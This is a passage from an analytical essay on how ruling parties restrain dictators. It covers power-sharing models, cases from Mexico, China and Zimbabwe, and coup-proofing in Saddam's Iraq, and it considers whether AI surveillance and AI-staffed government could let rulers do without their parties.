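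Brezhnev's group still had to plot in secret, but the party already had a committee that could lawfully dismiss the leader and a post for his replacement to fill. Plotters in a regime without such a party have to improvise both.

### What else a party does

Most ruling parties spend far more time on routine work for the regime than on restraining anyone. They give members jobs in return for services, which in Magaloni (2008), *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, include bringing out voters, spying on citizens and preventing riots in a member's own district. Local branches report complaints and failures to the capital, and members watch one another, as they did in Iraq's Ba'ath Party. AI might do some of this watching and reporting. A party can also settle who will lead next, so a leader's death does not start a fight.

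A leader can use the party's machinery against his colleagues, as Stalin did. A party is institutionalized when its rules on posts, decisions and succession bind the leader in practice. Such parties are much less common than parties that merely serve the leader.

### Making a leader's promises believable

A leader who gives an ally money or a post can take it back later. Magaloni uses a simple game to show why this is a problem. A potential rival either stays loyal or builds an organization of his own, perhaps with friends in the army. The leader decides whether to pay him, and then the rival decides whether to rebel.

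A leader has no reason to pay a rival who has stayed loyal, because that rival is no threat. Paying a rival who has built a strong organization is also pointless, since he can take the money and rebel anyway. Loyal allies therefore get nothing, which gives them a reason to become threats.

In a made-up example, suppose the top job is worth 10 a year to a rival. If he values each year at nine-tenths of the year before, the job is worth 100 in total. He loses 5 by conspiring and another 10 by rebelling, and a rebellion succeeds three times in ten. Rebelling is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 15 = 15 to him, compared with nothing for staying loyal.

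Magaloni's solution is for the leader to let the party decide who gets most offices, so that it can offer loyal members a career. Let n be a member's chance of holding an office in any year, o the value of that office next year, π the rate at which his offices improve as he climbs, and δ the weight he gives each year compared with the one before. If this continues indefinitely, loyalty is worth

nδo / (1 − δ(1 + π))

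If he has an even chance of an office worth 3, δ is 0.9 and offices gain 5% in value each year, loyalty is worth about 24.5, so he stays loyal. If offices don't gain value, loyalty is worth 13.5, and he should rebel. Even with the 5% gain, he should rebel if purges halve his chance of office, which cuts the value of loyalty to 12.3, or if he expects the party to last only two more years, which cuts it to 2.6. A leader who purges too often can therefore ruin the bargain that protects him.

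An ally can believe in his career prospects and still not know whether the leader is cheating him now. In the version of their article published in 2013, Boix and Svolik argue that regular meetings can help him find out. In the earlier illustration of their model, an honest ruler had about a 46% chance of losing power within ten years because his allies mistook bad years for theft. If the allies see the accounts at party meetings and correctly recognize nine bad years out of ten, his yearly risk falls from 6% to 0.6%, and his ten-year risk to about 6%.

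Fixed meetings also make some kinds of cheating obvious. If a leader is supposed to call the central committee twice a year and doesn't, every member notices, and knows that the others have noticed too. That matters to people who are afraid of rebelling alone. But his allies still have to act, and once they are too weak to threaten him, he can stop holding the meetings, as Boumédiène did in Algeria in 1967.

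The evidence for this argument is weaker than the theory. Boix and Svolik tested it on legislatures, but *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) notes that evidence that legislatures make such promises believable "remains limited". Magaloni's evidence is that party regimes last longer than military ones. Half of the military regimes between 1950 and 2000 were gone within five years. It took about thirty years for half of the single-party regimes to fall, and about twenty for half of the regimes whose dominant party allowed some opposition.

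These figures count regimes, though, so a party that obeyed one man for thirty years counts as a success. They also give little information about how the party worked, because Magaloni classes a civilian regime as single-party if one party holds every seat in the legislature.

### Parties that are mostly shells

Guinea under Ahmed Sékou Touré, its first president, would pass that test. It had one party, regular elections and an assembly that met twice a year to endorse what he proposed. Meng, in *Constraining Dictatorship* (2020), compares it with Tanzania under Julius Nyerere, which looked much the same from outside.

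Nyerere and Touré differed in how they filled senior posts and in the rules for succeeding them. During Nyerere's presidency, Tanzania's constitution gained a two-term limit and a detailed order of succession, and he kept the important cabinet posts filled. In Guinea, Touré had no prime minister or defence minister for more than half his rule, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average. Guinea's constitution had no clear procedure for replacing him. When he died in 1984, the army seized power and disbanded his party. Nyerere retired in 1985, and his party still governs Tanzania. When President John Magufuli died in office in 2021, the vice-president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, succeeded him as the constitution required.

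Guinea's experience is more typical. Dictators had a ruling party 87% of the time between 1946 and 2008, but 61% of ruling parties did not last more than a year after their founding leader died or left office. Even in regimes that researchers had classed as party-dominated, 43% of ruling parties did not last that long. *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes* (Meng 2019) concludes that strong parties are much rarer than scholars usually assume.

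Outliving the founder is an imperfect test of whether a party can restrain its leader. A party that collapses with its founder was probably weak, but one that survives may still have been unable to restrain him. The Soviet party did not restrain Stalin at all, yet it lasted 38 years after his death.

Meng attributes the shells to strong leaders, who seldom accept rules that bind them. Meng tested this on 46 African countries from independence to 2010, according to Wescott's (2021) review of *Constraining Dictatorship*. The strong leaders were those who had led their countries to independence, those who had taken power in a coup and those with oil money. Most of the weak ones had succeeded a stronger leader, and some got the job because they were weak. A weak leader has to offer his colleagues more to keep them from rebelling.

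The leader's concessions have to change who holds power. A vice-president or defence minister who stays in office can build a following, and with a written order of succession, everyone knows whom to support if the president breaks his word. In Meng's phrase, the leader "hands the (figurative) sword to someone else". Term limits matter less on this account, since they don't identify a successor. Leaders usually adopt succession rules in their first year and rarely revoke them. Regimes that have these rules and share out senior posts last longer, face fewer coup attempts and are much more likely to change leaders peacefully.

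Some of that may reflect the weakness of the leaders who accept such rules. A president whose colleagues could overthrow him will behave carefully whether or not there is a succession rule. Meng's opening comparison also fits the theory poorly, because Nyerere and Touré were both strong, as independence leaders, but only one accepted the rules.

An heir can be a threat too, since he may not want to wait. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng, 2021) argues that constitutional succession rules reduce the danger of a coup and help the heir take office peacefully. But an undergraduate thesis by Lee argues that in most cases successors do not make a ruler safer. It finds that authoritarian regimes had a formal successor only about 21% of the time between 1966 and 2023. More rulers would presumably appoint a successor if doing so made them safer.

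### Does fighting together help?

Where institutions are weak, a leader may have to give an ally real force to make his promises believable, and the ally could then use that force to overthrow him. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) treat this as a catch-22. It is a form of the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him.

Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* (2022), argue that rebels often establish credible power sharing before they reach the capital. A guerrilla leader has to let his commanders run their own units or he will lose the war. By the time they win, the leader and his commanders have trusted one another with their lives for years, so a promise to keep sharing power is easier to believe. In their data on African regimes from 1960 to 2017, those founded by rebels had a separate defence minister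 in 83% of years, compared with 56% for other regimes. Rebel regimes also had fewer coups and were less likely to collapse.

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that a long and violent struggle leaves a revolutionary party, such as those of China, Vietnam and Cuba, with disciplined members, bitter enemies and an army commanded by party veterans. The struggle also tends to destroy the churches, landowners or old officer corps that could have organized an opposition. *The Autocratic Ruling Parties Dataset* (Miller, 2020), which covers every ruling party from 1940 to 2015, likewise finds that revolutionary origins matter to how a party fares.

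But a party can unite against its enemies and still be unable to control its leader. Mao and Castro both led parties of this kind. In Eritrea, the rebels who won independence after a thirty-year war formed a ruling party that has not held a congress since 1994. In 2001 fifteen senior members, most of them veterans of the war, published a letter asking President Isaias Afwerki to convene the party's council and the national assembly. That September the government arrested the eleven who were in the country and had not recanted, and it has never put them on trial. They had fought beside Isaias for decades, but he controlled the security forces.

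### Mexico's single terms

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, the PRI, changed presidents every six years for most of the twentieth century. Its founders were generals and regional bosses who had fought one another in the revolution. The constitution of 1917 already banned re-election, but Álvaro Obregón, a former president, had the ban relaxed so he could run again. He won in July 1928, and an assassin killed him before he took office.

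Plutarco Elías Calles, the outgoing president, promised not to seek another term, and in 1929 he founded the party that became the PRI. Magaloni credits his promise with making the bargain among the warlords believable. A rival who could expect the presidency to fall vacant had a reason to wait his turn instead of killing the president.

At first Calles kept his promise only formally, and he remained the most powerful man in Mexico while three other men served as president in six years. Lázaro Cárdenas, who took office in 1934, broke Calles's hold on power by winning over the army and the unions, and deported him in 1936. Cárdenas left office on time in 1940, and so did every later PRI president.

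A Mexican president had enormous power while in office. He controlled the ruling party, the PRI, and picked his own successor. The party limited how long he ruled much more than what he did, but the fixed end date shaped his colleagues' behaviour. Each new president brought thousands of new people into government, so ambitious politicians stood to lose if the current one stayed. When supporters of President Miguel Alemán suggested keeping him in office around 1950, Cárdenas was among the senior figures who objected.

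Politicians who lost out could also leave the party and run against it. Magaloni argues that even unfair elections can restrain a leader, because they let his allies damage him without a coup. In 1988 Cárdenas's son Cuauhtémoc, who had quit the PRI, officially received 31% of the presidential vote, but many Mexicans believe he won. The threat of defection may have made presidents more generous to their colleagues, but it also made the regime less secure, and in 2000 the PRI lost the presidency.

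### China's two terms

China's leaders also tried to prevent a return to one-man rule. Mao Zedong dominated the Communist Party until he died in 1976. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had twice purged, told the party in 1980 that the system wrongly gave one person too much power and let officials keep their jobs for life. The constitution of 1982 limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. Under unwritten norms that developed alongside it, senior leaders retired at about 68, and a likely successor joined the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, years before he took over. Jiang Zemin passed the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002, and Hu passed it to Xi Jinping in 2012.

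Meng describes twentieth-century China as a well-known case of highly institutionalized dictatorship. But the written term limit applied only to the presidency, the weakest of the three posts China's top leader normally holds. The other two are general secretary of the party and chairman of the Central Military Commission. Deng was never president or general secretary, but he and other elderly leaders pushed out two general secretaries, in 1987 and 1989.

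The retirement norm benefited particular people from the beginning. In 1997 the leadership set the age at 70, which removed Jiang's rival Qiao Shi, who was 72. Jiang was 71 and stayed. In 2002 the age dropped to 68, and another of his rivals, Li Ruihuan, had just turned 68. Jiang kept the military chairmanship for almost two years after handing over the party leadership.

Other evidence suggests that the norms had some force. Nobody aged 68 or over received a new Politburo term in 2002, 2007, 2012 or 2017. Hu gave up his party and military posts together in November 2012 and the presidency four months later, although Jiang had set a precedent for keeping the military post longer.

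But Hu may have had little choice. *In the Shadows of Great Men*, by Junyan Jiang, Tianyang Xi and Haojun Xie, argues that when ageing leaders try to manage the succession, they create an important but temporary check on those who follow. The paper uses word counts from Google's scanned books to measure leaders' power across many autocracies. Its argument fits China well. Jiang Zemin's allies surrounded Hu throughout his time in office, while Xi Jinping faced retired leaders who were growing old and whose followers he could purge.

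Xi first sidelined the people who might have replaced him. In July 2017 the party dismissed Sun Zhengcai, one of two Politburo members widely seen as possible successors, and that October nobody young enough to succeed Xi joined the Standing Committee. On 11 March 2018 the national legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. Xi, then 69, took a third term as general secretary in October 2022 and as president in March 2023.

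The rules probably reflected a balance of power more than they created one. A limit is tested only when a strong leader wants to exceed it, and this one failed the first time that happened. The limit did make Xi's intentions public, which in Boix and Svolik's model should have helped his colleagues act together. They did nothing, and he has since removed most of his top generals. In Mexico, a president who stayed on would have blocked thousands of careers, whereas in China the expected handover mattered most to a few possible heirs, who by 2018 could not insist on it.

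### When colleagues can enforce the rules

A party can restrain its leader if enough senior members can keep their positions without his favour, meet without his permission and agree on a replacement. They also need the security forces to side with them or at least stay neutral. Zimbabwe's ruling party, ZANU-PF, met these conditions in November 2017. Robert Mugabe, who had led the party since before independence in 1980, dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, apparently so that his own wife, Grace, could succeed him. Mnangagwa had allies among the generals, many of whom had fought in the same guerrilla war. The army confined Mugabe to his house, the party's central committee replaced him with Mnangagwa, and Mugabe resigned two days later as parliament began to impeach him.

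| Case | Could a party body act without the leader's consent? | Replacement | Security forces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1964 | Yes | Brezhnev | KGB chief backed the plotters | Leader removed |
| Eritrea, 2001 | No, he refused to convene it | None agreed | Obeyed the leader | Critics jailed |
| Zimbabwe, 2017 | Yes, once the army had moved | Mnangagwa | Army turned on the leader | Leader removed |
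| China, 2018 | Unlikely, since the general secretary calls Politburo meetings | None in place | Under Xi's command | Term limit abolished |

Four cases are too few to show which condition matters most. The plotters had armed support in both removals, so neither shows that a party could have removed its leader alone. In Zimbabwe, the party's vote still mattered because it gave the generals a way to replace Mugabe without taking office themselves.

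A party that removes one leader may still fail to restrain the next. In October 2024 ZANU-PF's annual conference called for Mnangagwa to stay in office until 2030, two years past the end of his final term.

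## Can AI take over the work that makes a ruling party necessary?

A leader who resents the limits his party puts on him may still need its members to watch officials and run the government. If AI could do that work, he could let the party become little more than a name, as Touré did in Guinea, and lose less by doing so. Many governments already use AI to watch the public, and China also uses it to watch officials. There is much less evidence on how this affects the people around a leader.

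### Do rulers with more AI surveillance share less power?

In *When Algorithms Replace Parties*, Martínez Pérez (2026) studied 65 authoritarian regimes in the Global South and East between 2000 and 2023. Rulers have long relied on parties for information about citizens and fellow politicians. Martínez Pérez argues that facial recognition and predictive policing let a ruler find out more for himself, while his allies learn nothing new about him. Allies who think he is watching them hide their opinions and talk less to one another, which makes it harder for them to bargain as a group. The ruler can then manage with fewer of them.

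To test this, Martínez Pérez combined an index of AI surveillance with expert ratings of political parties from the V-Party dataset. The analysis compares each regime with itself in other years and allows for changes that affected every regime at once. Where regimes had adopted AI surveillance, ruling coalitions tended to be smaller, ruling parties more cohesive and power more personal, and opposition parties tended to hold fewer seats.

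One result fits the study's title poorly. Ruling parties' local branches were stronger where regimes had adopted AI surveillance, although the branches should have had less to do if algorithms were replacing them. Martínez Pérez suggests that rulers turn the branches into tools for controlling territory. That makes sense if a camera can show a ruler where trouble is but he still needs people there to deal with it. When Martínez Pérez presented the study again in September 2026, the abstract left out this result and used more causal language for the others, describing AI surveillance as reducing the allies' bargaining power.

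The causation could run the other way. A leader who is already pushing his allies aside may buy surveillance systems as part of the same effort, and comparing a regime with itself over time does not rule that out. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to take this seriously. It covers 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI, with buyers in 136 countries. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of political unrest, and their political institutions tended to deteriorate at the same time. Their purchases had not been rising before the unrest began, and they did not buy more of other advanced technologies. Unrest therefore seems to have led governments to buy surveillance, and it could also have led a ruler to drop allies he no longer trusted.

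The study's surveillance data also have problems. They come from Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index* (2022), which covers smart-city systems, public facial recognition, smart policing and social media monitoring. The index does not cover the monitoring of officials, so the study cannot show that any ruler used these systems on his allies. Most of the index's sources date from 2017 to 2022, and they contain little information on the first half of the study's period. IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* objected that an earlier version of the index misjudged how much more heavily China uses the technology than Western democracies do. Feldstein corrected parts of that version in response.

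The party ratings are also rough. *Varieties of party identity and organization (v-party) dataset V1* (Lührmann, Düpont and colleagues, 2020) contains expert ratings of parties at each election from 1970 to 2019, so the ratings can miss changes between elections and end four years before the study does. A party can look cohesive because its members agree with the leader or because they are afraid to disagree. Martínez Pérez predicts fear, but in Kaire's measure cohesion counts toward allies' influence. The September abstract also refers to "personalistic legitimation", in which a regime justifies its rule by the leader's personal qualities, but a regime can do this even if the leader doesn't control its appointments.

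The results could mean that AI surveillance weakens a ruler's allies, or that rulers whose allies are already weak buy more of it.

### China's monitoring of its officials

*Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (Chen, South China Morning Post, 2019) describes an early Chinese system for detecting corrupt officials. The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed Zero Trust with the Communist Party's discipline bodies. It drew on more than 150 government databases to map an official's family and friends, and looked for signs such as a jump in savings, a new car or a relative's bid for a government contract. It alerted the authorities if the estimated chance that the official was corrupt passed a set level. Since 2012 it had helped catch 8,721 officials, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

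The project ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's total, in relatively poor and isolated regions. One researcher told Chen that this was meant to avoid large-scale resistance from the bureaucracy. Officials were still unwilling to provide data, and some asked what law allowed a computer to read it. At least three local governments in Hunan province switched the system off, and the researchers had little hope of extending it nationwide. Most of this account comes from people who worked on the project and had reason to blame the officials. The system was also bad at explaining why it suspected someone, which might have put off even honest users.

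The setback did not last. According to *用AI查贪官*, from the Chinese column 马江博说趋势 (2026), Zhejiang province launched a system in 2021 that now links 153 databases and runs more than 2,900 models. By August 2025 it had produced 198,000 red warnings, and investigators had confirmed 73% of them. Even by these official figures, more than 50,000 warnings remained unconfirmed.

Most of Zhejiang's models do fairly simple work. Investigators turned the methods used in more than 1,000 past cases into about 300 rules, and the system checks records against them. Near the city of Ningbo, a village official collected a public allowance while claiming more than 50,000 yuan in unemployment benefits. Each payment looked proper in its own department's files, and the fraud showed up only when the system combined them. In another case, the system checked old tenders and found a winning bidder with a suspiciously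 high score. That led investigators to Feng Jiang, who managed state assets and had taken bribes to influence the people judging the bids. According to a local investigator quoted in The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, there were too many tenders for people to look at every project.

Other parts of China have their own systems, but there is no national platform, and investigators still decide whether to bring a case. Large language models mostly support their work, but they can save a lot of time. Stefanie Kam of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes a case in which the Chinese model DeepSeek traced bribes through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, a job that would have taken three months by hand. In January 2026 the party's top discipline body promised more digital supervision (Yang, 2026, *AI, big data to be deployed to fight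 graft*).

Corruption is much easier to find this way than disloyalty, because money leaves records. It may also be all a leader needs to find, because where corruption is as common as it is in China, a faster search gives him grounds to remove many officials he distrusts for other reasons. Discipline authorities there punished 412,000 people in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's anti-graft chief stresses anti-corruption work during local inspection* (2026). Only 74 of them held provincial or ministerial rank or higher. So far the documented AI cases mostly concern village officials, school uniforms and housing repairs, and there is no public evidence that AI played a part in the fall of Xi's generals.

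One city has gone further towards judging political behaviour. *科技赋能政治监督* (2026), an article in the discipline authorities' newspaper 中国纪检监察报, describes a system that scores party committees on their "political ecology", the party's term for the health of political conduct in an organization. The system uses about 57,000 pieces of data from 27 public bodies and issues warnings graded by risk. The committees quickly receive their results, so this looks more like ordinary supervision than a hunt for plotters, although a leader could use the same scores for another purpose.

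Cowhig (2026) points out in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* that whether such systems strengthen the national leader depends on who controls the data and decides what counts as abnormal. Local officials can use them for their own purposes. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how officials reportedly turned depositors' covid health codes red during a 2022 banking scandal in Henan province to stop them travelling to a protest. A leader who centralizes everything to prevent this must trust whoever runs the central system. Al-Bakr and Saddam trusted Nadhim Kazzar with Iraq's public security department until he tried to overthrow them.

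### Would false alarms protect plotters?

Anastasopoulos and Lian think people overrate AI as a tool for finding a regime's enemies. A prediction system scores people by how risky they seem, and the regime must choose the score at which the police act. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people and may provoke a backlash, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better software can shift the errors but not remove them, because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and local officials adjust the data to please their superiors. If a regime has staff check each warning, it loses the speed that made AI attractive.

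They give the example of a system that is 99% accurate in a country where one citizen in 10,000 is a threat. If this means that it classifies 99% of threats and 99% of everyone else correctly, then among a million citizens it would find 99 of the 100 threats and wrongly flag 9,999 other people. Only about 1% of the people it flagged would be real threats.

A ruling elite is far smaller, and any plotters would make up a much larger share of it. The table uses invented numbers to apply Anastasopoulos and Lian's arithmetic to this case, which they do not do themselves.

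| Group and accuracy | Real threats | Threats flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 citizens, 99% | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 500 officials, 99% | 10 | 9.9 | 4.9 | 67% |
| 500 officials, 99%, but half the plotters evade detection | 10 | 5 | 4.9 | 51% |
| 500 officials, 90% | 10 | 9 | 49 | 16% |
| 500 officials, 99%, no plot | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% |

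A system with 99% accuracy gives the leader a list of about 15 officials, two-thirds of whom are plotting. The police can follow all 15, but they could not follow 10,000 citizens. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for identifying known people and sorting leads for human review. Senior officials are all known people, and the state already has their photographs, phone numbers and bank details.

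The 99% accuracy figure is doubtful. Chinese investigators have hundreds of thousands of corruption cases a year to train a system on and check its results against. But most regimes have had only a few coup plots, each different, and the plotters who hid best may never have been recorded. A leader would therefore struggle to tell whether his system was 99% or 90% accurate. At 90%, it would flag 49 loyal officials along with nine plotters.

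He also doesn't know whether there is a plot. If plots occur in only one year out of ten, and a 99% accurate system scans everyone once a year, only 17% of the people it flags over the decade will be plotters.

Plotters would adapt too, perhaps by leaving their phones at home, meeting at family gatherings and recruiting only people they have known for years. But these precautions make a plot slower and smaller, and recruiting remains dangerous. If each of ten plotters has an independent 10% chance of being detected, there is a 65% chance that the system detects at least one. Interrogators may then get the other names from that person.

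A mistake about a general is more dangerous than a mistake about a citizen. In the earlier illustration, a comfortable ally should rebel only if the chance of success was above 73%, but 50% was enough for one who expected a purge. Suppose the leader runs the 99% accurate system every month, and its mistakes are independent from month to month. Over a year, it will flag about 56 of the 490 loyal officials at least once. If he dismisses everyone it flags, he gives the others a reason to turn on him before it flags them too. He would do better to investigate quietly, but he would need investigators he can trust.

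So false alarms would give plotters some protection, mainly by making it risky for a leader to act on a warning, but little protection from a patient leader with good investigators.

Surveillance might also weaken allies without catching anyone, if they believe it works. In a survey experiment in Kazakhstan, Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, found that people who thought they were under surveillance were less willing to express political views. In *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, Karpa adds that those with access to foreign or alternative news held back most, because they knew how far their opinions differed from the official line. A ruler's allies usually know much that the official line leaves out. But the experiment only tested what people would say in a survey, and a minister who fears for his life may take more risks than a survey respondent.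 The fear may also wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance in China affects behaviour less as citizens get used to it.

### Governing with fewer officials

Officials limit a leader even when none of them is plotting against him. They know things he doesn't, delay orders they dislike and make thousands of decisions he never hears about. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that these practical obstacles have restrained American presidents more than the Constitution has. The federal government has nearly three million employees, and no president can supervise them all.

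Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove much of this obstacle. A president's staff could train a model on his speeches, orders and social media posts until it predicted his preferences well. They could then run every memo and draft rule past the model, including those on subjects he had never thought about, and occasionally ask him to check a few of its answers. Parts of this are already happening in a crude form. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an offer of resignation. It later asked employees to describe their week's work and used AI to judge whether that work was essential. Rozenshtein argues that the same tools could be used to look for disloyalty.

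AI models that screen officials' writing would find disloyal passages, at least until officials learned which wording the models flagged. But an official who dislikes an order can write an enthusiastic memo about it and then do nothing.

A leader could avoid that problem by having AI do the work. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) raises concerns about AI agents that could do any computer-based job as well as a human expert. Unless the law required otherwise, such agents would probably obey the president, and they would not leak to the press or worry that a later government might prosecute them. O'Keefe and colleagues also write that AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. American agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, about half of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump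 promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The inventory counts a tool that summarizes letters the same as one that replaces an office.

Some government work already needs far fewer people. According to Rozenshtein, 20 people using Project Maven, the Defense Department's system for analysing video, can do work that used to take 2,000. A few people loyal to a leader might likewise direct AI agents to draft laws, check budgets, assess taxes and pay pensions, work that would otherwise take whole departments.

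Governing, however, is harder to hand over to AI than analysing video or writing code. A programmer can test code and discard it if it fails, but a government can't test a tax policy that way before people have to pay the tax. If it stops the wrong people's pensions, it may learn of the mistake only after they have gone hungry. Taxpayers also change their behaviour when the rules change, and subordinates who hide bad news will hide it from an AI system too. Somebody still has to inspect dams, talk to striking miners and evict families that have not paid their rent. The stronger local party structures in Martínez Pérez's study may reflect this need for people to do such work locally.

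The officials who remain might do little to check the leader. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems used for surveillance, policing and similar work in six countries, including China, Russia and the United States. It found that human oversight often failed because the people using the systems did not follow the rules for it. So even if a leader kept officials to sign every decision, they might exercise little judgement.

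Automation could also give a leader's allies a reason to rebel. In Magaloni's model, allies stay loyal because they expect the party to give them offices. With the numbers used earlier, an ally with a 50% chance of an office valued loyalty at 24.5 and rebellion at 15. If AI eliminated two-fifths of the offices, his chance would fall to 30% and the value of loyalty to about 14.7, so he would do better to rebel. The leader could avoid this by keeping the posts and their salaries while AI did the work, which would also leave his allies with less power to obstruct him.

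## What does a ruler give up by guarding against coups?

Besides officials who can delay his orders, a leader has to worry about soldiers, who can remove him. Even if AI did most of his government's paperwork, he would still need armed men to deal with foreign enemies, rebels and crowds, and he would have to keep those men from turning on him. Measures that make this harder for them are called coup-proofing. Most of them make it harder for officers to act together, which also makes it harder for them to fight a war.

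A ruler can try to buy his officers' loyalty with money and equipment. But Sudduth's review of the research, *Coup-proofing and civil war* (2016), warns that a better-equipped army is also better able to stage a coup.

### Loyal officers and rival forces

Many rulers promote relatives, party members or people from their own region or ethnic group, who would lose a lot if the ruler fell. Other officers then learn that skill won't advance their careers, and some commands go to people who don't know the job. Under Saddam Hussein, some lieutenant colonels became major generals and took over divisions without holding any of the posts in between, according to *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge 2011), a dissertation that draws on captured Iraqi records and tapes. In 1980 a division commander told Saddam that a capable officer had missed promotion only because he wasn't in the party. Saddam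 approved the promotion only after a long discussion of the officer's loyalty.

Counterbalancing means setting up rival armed forces that watch one another and can fight one another. Iraq's ruling party had its own militia, the Popular Army, which grew from 100,000 men in 1979 to about half a million during the war with Iran. Neither the militia nor the Republican Guard, an elite force that protected the regime, answered to the regular chain of command. Army officers who wanted to overthrow Saddam would have had to either risk exposure by recruiting people in these forces or fight their way into Baghdad.

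De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, used 16 case studies and new data on security forces in many countries to test how well rulers can prevent coups by counterbalancing the regular army with other forces. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, mainly because some soldiers had a reason to resist, and less because the plot was harder to coordinate. But these rulers did not face fewer coup attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, attributes this increase to resentment in the regular army.

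Other studies report conflicting results on coup attempts. Sudduth's review cites a study by Powell in which larger paramilitary forces were associated with fewer attempts, but the number of rival forces made no difference. In another, by Böhmelt and Pilster, attempts were most common where rulers counterbalanced either very little or a great deal. Much of this earlier work relied on an annual survey of the world's armed forces whose contributors defined paramilitary forces inconsistently. De Bruin instead recorded whether each force was independent of the military command, which is closer to what the theory describes.

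If creating a new force can provoke a coup, a ruler has to choose carefully when to do it. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, examines how dictators divide their forces despite the risk of retaliation. It starts from the premise that timing is essential and focuses on the period after a failed coup. Personalism also tends to rise in that period, so a ruler may be able to set up a new guard while his officers are too weak to object.

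Rival forces compete for money and recruits, seldom train together and may have no common commander below the ruler. Members of Iraq's Popular Army usually got about two months' training, mostly with small arms. Pilster and Böhmelt found that in battles between 1965 and 1999, the more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more men it lost for each defender killed. Talmadge warns that casualties are a poor measure of skill, because an army that surrenders at once loses few men. Pilster and Böhmelt's finding is still consistent with the case studies.

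### Watching officers and keeping them apart

A presidential guard can fight a coup, but it may not hear about the plot in time to prevent it. Political officers serve inside ordinary units to watch for disloyalty and detect plots earlier. The regime recruits them from groups it trusts and trains them to gather intelligence. They report to the regime, often through the ruling party, so that it can move against suspects before they act.

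Matthews (2022), in *Don’t turn around, der Kommissar’s in town*, studied dictatorships from 1950 to 2010 and found strong evidence that political officers prevent coup attempts. They did little to stop an attempt once it had begun, because they were scattered across many units and could not assemble as a force. Mozambique introduced political officers in 1978, three years after a failed coup, and has had no further attempt in over forty years, despite a long civil war. Its ruling party may also have helped prevent coups.

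Political officers can also slow an army down. Early in the war with Iran, Iraqi commanders were often afraid to attack or retreat without permission from headquarters or their political officer.

Rotating commanders frequently keeps them from building a personal following. Soldiers are unlikely to risk their lives in a coup for a colonel who arrived two months ago, but they may not trust him in battle either.

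Limits on training and communication do the most direct damage. Tanks, infantry and aircraft may have to move together at short notice to seize a capital, and a modern attack on a foreign army requires much the same, so a large joint exercise is practice for both. Saddam restricted training so heavily before the war that he later told his officers, "We have been in war ... without training". He sent few of them to the Soviet Union to learn to use their modern weapons, because he feared they would come back with communist ideas.

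Iraqi officers avoided talking to one another in case someone accused them of plotting. They also hid defeats from Saddam because reporting one could lead to execution, so no reinforcements came. Senior officers later said they often got news of the front sooner from the media than from their own commanders.

### What happened when Saddam relaxed the controls

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. It had more and better weapons, but Iran had about three times as many people. By the middle of 1982 Iran had regained most of the land it had lost, and the war settled into a bloody stalemate, fought mostly on Iraqi soil.

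Saddam made some changes from 1982, such as promoting officers who had fought well, but he made the large ones after Iran captured the Faw peninsula in early 1986. He expanded the Republican Guard from two brigades at the start of the war to more than two dozen, and moved outstanding officers into it from the rest of the army. Its units left the front to retrain, and practised attacks on full-size copies of Iranian positions. Saddam also stopped rotating officers, withdrew many political officers and gave commanders more freedom to run their own battles.

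The first results were modest. When Iran attacked near Basra in January 1987, some regular infantry units collapsed, while the Guard units held. Iraqi counterattacks still failed because tanks and infantry could not work together. Iraq then launched five offensives in quick succession. In the first half of 1988 it won back virtually all the land it had lost in the previous five years, and Iran accepted a ceasefire in August.

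Talmadge compares the Guard with its own earlier performance and with other Iraqi units. The ruler and national culture were the same throughout, so neither can explain why the Guard improved. But the Guard also had better officers and new equipment, Iran had lost perhaps 50,000 men in its last major offensives, and Iraq was using chemical weapons. Kenneth Pollack, who has studied Arab armies, also stresses that the Guard's operations were heavily scripted. Relaxing the controls probably helped a good deal, but we can't tell from this case how much, or which change mattered most.

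South Vietnam allows a second comparison within one army, because its leaders spared the 1st Division most of the controls they imposed on other units. The division fought about as well as North Vietnamese units in the main battles of 1968, 1971 and 1972, though not in 1975.

While Saddam improved the Guard, he moved many of its original members into a new Special Republican Guard to protect him in Baghdad. After the war, he removed much of the main Guard's top leadership. The army was ineffective again by 1991. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes both the improvement and the decline to Saddam's view of where the greatest danger lay.

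### Does a foreign threat make a coup more likely?

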